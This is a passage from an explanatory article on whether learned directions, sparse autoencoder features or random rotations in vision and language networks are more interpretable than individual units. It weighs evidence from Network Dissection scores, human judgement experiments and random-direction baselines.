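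In VGG16, the learned rotation raised S¹ but not S², so its axes matched concepts more closely in total but did not cover more of them. Several axes often had the same label. Directions trained with labels for 660 objects and parts had a much higher S² than the learned rotation, because each had its own concept, but a lower S¹. In VGG16, their S¹ was lower even than that of the units. The best basis therefore depends on whether one wants many close matches or many different concepts.

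#### Whether the score rewards the search

These gains could be partly circular. The search favours axes that are active at only a few locations, and Network Dissection scores axes using small masks, so the search may optimise a property that itself raises the score.

The runs without the penalty for unused axes are evidence against a simple version of this objection. They also optimised sparsity, but their S¹ was far below that of the units, so sparsity alone is not enough for a high score.

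But the penalty may have helped the axes score well. With the settings for AlexNet, it applies to any axis that is on at fewer than about 0.27 percent (0.7 / 256) of all locations, which is similar to the 0.5 percent that a standard Network Dissection mask covers.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also scored the learned axes with the thresholds from the search, but scored the units with the standard thresholds, which produce masks covering 0.5 percent of the pixels. If a concept covers 5 percent of the pixels, a mask that lies entirely within it has an IoU of only 0.10 at the standard size, but 0.40 if the mask covers 2 percent of the pixels. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better thresholds instead of better axes. Scoring both bases with the same kind of threshold would separate the two effects.

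The search also used images from Broden, though not their labels, and the researchers calculated the scores on other Broden images. The networks had learned their units from different collections, so the learned axes may have had an advantage. Finally, every search started from the unit basis, so the results show that the search can reach a better basis from the units, but not that it would find one from a random start.

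### Evidence from human judgements

Human judgements of the images that activate a direction do not depend on Broden's vocabulary or the IoU cut-off, but they are expensive to collect. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, David Klindt and colleagues therefore replaced them with a formula. Their interpretability index is the average similarity among the five images that activate a direction most, as measured by another trained network.

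They checked this similarity measure against an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The automated version chose whichever new image was more similar to any of the nine top images. Its choices matched people's choices moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet50 (AUC up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance) and less well in later layers.

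Klindt and colleagues examined only an early layer, with 256 units, in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They grouped the layer's vectors with K-means, a standard clustering method, and used the centre of each group as a direction. These directions had a higher average interpretability index than the units, and also than the directions from a sparse autoencoder and three older methods of decomposing a layer.

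The participants judged only units, so the evidence for the learned directions comes from the index alone. K-means groups images that the network represents similarly, and the index is higher for similar images, so the comparison favours directions found this way. The learned directions still had an advantage when the researchers tested less extreme images and when they measured similarity by colour or object class. The advantage was largest for colour.

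Klindt and colleagues also added the standardised values of two units and compared the sum's interpretability index with that of the more interpretable unit. Most sums scored lower, but a good fraction scored higher. The more interpretable a unit was on its own, the less its index rose, even in its best pairing. Mixing units at random therefore usually makes them harder to interpret, as in the rotation experiment.

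#### People judging both units and directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested learned directions on people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The figures below come from the revised version, published in 2026. The team recruited 481 participants for three online experiments, and 392 met the requirements for inclusion.

The task was similar to the one used by Zimmermann and colleagues. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a learned direction, along with nine contrast images, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. After a practice session, each participant did this for either 40 units or 40 directions. The researchers tested 80 units from each of two networks.

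They derived one learned direction from each unit in three steps:

1. Find the 300 images that activate the unit most.
2. Use non-negative matrix factorisation on the layer's vectors for these images. This method approximates each vector as a sum of ten directions, with no negative weights.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest across the 300 images.

If a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, for example, this procedure could isolate the more common of the two.

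In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose correctly without seeing the relevant pattern. For example, if all the contrast images show monkeys, the new image without a monkey is probably the right answer. In the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrast images from the same classes as the top images or from related classes.

| Experiment | Network | Correct for units | Correct for learned directions |
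|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, matched contrast images | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, matched contrast images | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with learned directions than with units in all three experiments. In experiment II, the error rate was more than a third lower with learned directions, at 14.9 percent compared with 23.8 percent for units. Guessing would give 50 percent. People recognised learned directions more easily in deeper layers, but there was no significant trend for units. Learned directions might therefore help more in a late layer, such as AlexNet's conv5, than in an early one.

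The learned directions were also at least as important to the networks' outputs as the units. Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the outputs were to changes along each direction. They found no significant difference in ResNet50, while VGG16's outputs were slightly more sensitive to the learned directions.

To see how closely the learned directions follow the units, the researchers calculated

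H = (√p − Σ|dᵢ| / √(Σdᵢ²)) / (√p − 1),

where p is the number of units in the layer and dᵢ is the direction's weight on unit i. H is 1 for a single unit and 0 for a direction with equal weights on all of them. It averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, these values correspond to an even spread over about 100 and 86 units. A random direction would have an H of about 0.22, equivalent to about 163 units. The learned directions are thus more concentrated than random ones, but far from matching single units.

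People did about equally well with units from ResNet50 and VGG16, but better with learned directions from ResNet50 than with those from VGG16. Counts of interpretable units, including those from Network Dissection, may therefore underrate networks that spread their features over many units.

For each learned direction, Colin and colleagues ranked only the 2,500 images that activated the corresponding unit most and the 400 that activated it least, so other images in the full collection could activate the direction more. Each direction also describes one unit's top images, so the 80 directions do not form a basis for any layer. The study did not include randomly rotated axes, so it does not show how close random directions would come to the 76 to 79 percent for units. Random directions often have coherent top images, so they could score well above 50 percent.

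### Sparse autoencoders and frozen random directions

Sparse autoencoders can learn directions for a whole layer at once, often more than the layer has units. According to Colin and colleagues, early work on language models by Bricken and colleagues (2023) found these directions substantially more interpretable than units, although one of the paper's authors rated all 162 examples alone.

More recent results in vision models are mixed. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision models and three image collections. To score a direction, they divided each image into 16 patches and used one model to describe each patch. A language model then used the descriptions and the direction's activity to explain what the direction detects, and used that explanation to predict its activity on other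 images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

| Type of autoencoder | Average score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK (keeps only the strongest directions) | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (adds directions one at a time) | 0.28 to 0.43 |

All the autoencoders rebuilt the original vectors well, explaining 89 to 99 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee directions that were easy to explain. Several other common interpretability measures were also inconsistent with this score and with one another. The low scores may partly reflect the method, because a written description of a patch leaves out much of what it shows.

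A small survey gave the automated score some support. The score correlated at 0.62 with human participants' scores, but the survey covered only 14 images and two directions, and the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the autoencoders only with one another, so the results do not show whether the autoencoders improved on the models' own units.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports human tests of autoencoder directions in six vision models. Models whose directions had simpler, more compressible maps of activity tended to be more interpretable. This relationship was statistically significant for only one of three measures, and six models are a small sample.

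#### What random directions can achieve

A comparison between learned directions and units also needs random directions as a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) provides one for autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. An autoencoder's encoder determines which directions are active for an input, and its decoder holds the directions used to rebuild the vector. The researchers trained versions in which the encoder or the decoder stayed frozen at its random starting values, and one in which the decoder could move only slightly from them. All were competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on the standard measures.

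This held for three types of autoencoder. TopK clearly recovered more of the true features in artificial data, but this advantage disappeared in the language model. Even in ordinary training, the decoder's directions had barely moved from their random starting points after 10 percent of training steps, although reconstruction quality had already levelled off.

This may be consistent with the rotation experiment, in which random axes did much worse than units. An autoencoder can combine different directions for each input, whereas a rotated axis is a single fixed direction. Autoencoders can also have many more directions. In a layer of 256 units, the largest overlap between a given concept's direction and any of 256 random axes is about 0.18. With 64 times as many random directions, it would be about 0.25. The tests also used different measures, and language models may not behave like image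 networks.

Neither Doumanoglou et al. nor Colin et al. included a random version of their own method, so their studies have no comparable baseline.

### Units between random and learned directions

Units can be more interpretable than random directions and still not be the best description of a layer. In AlexNet, random rotations lower the number of unique detectors, while a learned rotation scores higher than the units. In ResNet-50, Godfrey and colleagues found fewer detectors after random rotation, while people found learned directions easier to recognise than units. The two results for each network come from different layers and measures, but in both networks units rank between random and learned directions.

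The rotation experiment could not have revealed this, because a unit can score high in Network Dissection even when it is far from its concept's direction. In the ideal layer described earlier, each of 256 concepts appears at 1 percent of locations and has its own axis. Suppose the units are turned about 60 degrees away from these axes, so that each has a weight of 0.5 on its own concept and small weights on all the others.

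| Axes | Weight on the concept | IoU | Correlation with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept axes | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Units, turned by 60 degrees | 0.5 | about 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Best randomly rotated axis | 0.18 | about 0.07 | 0.18 |

The turned unit has a value of around 0.5 where its concept is present. The other concepts almost never add up to that much, so the unit's highest 0.5 percent of values still come almost entirely from its own concept. Its IoU is therefore as high as a perfectly aligned unit's, and a random rotation would lower both by the same amount. A correlation would differ between the two units because it uses all the values.

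The partial rotations in the 2017 experiment cannot rule out a better basis either. There are 32,640 independent ways to turn a set of 256 axes, so a random rotation, however small, will almost never turn them towards a particular better set. The count can fall with every random rotation tried, even if a carefully chosen one would raise it.
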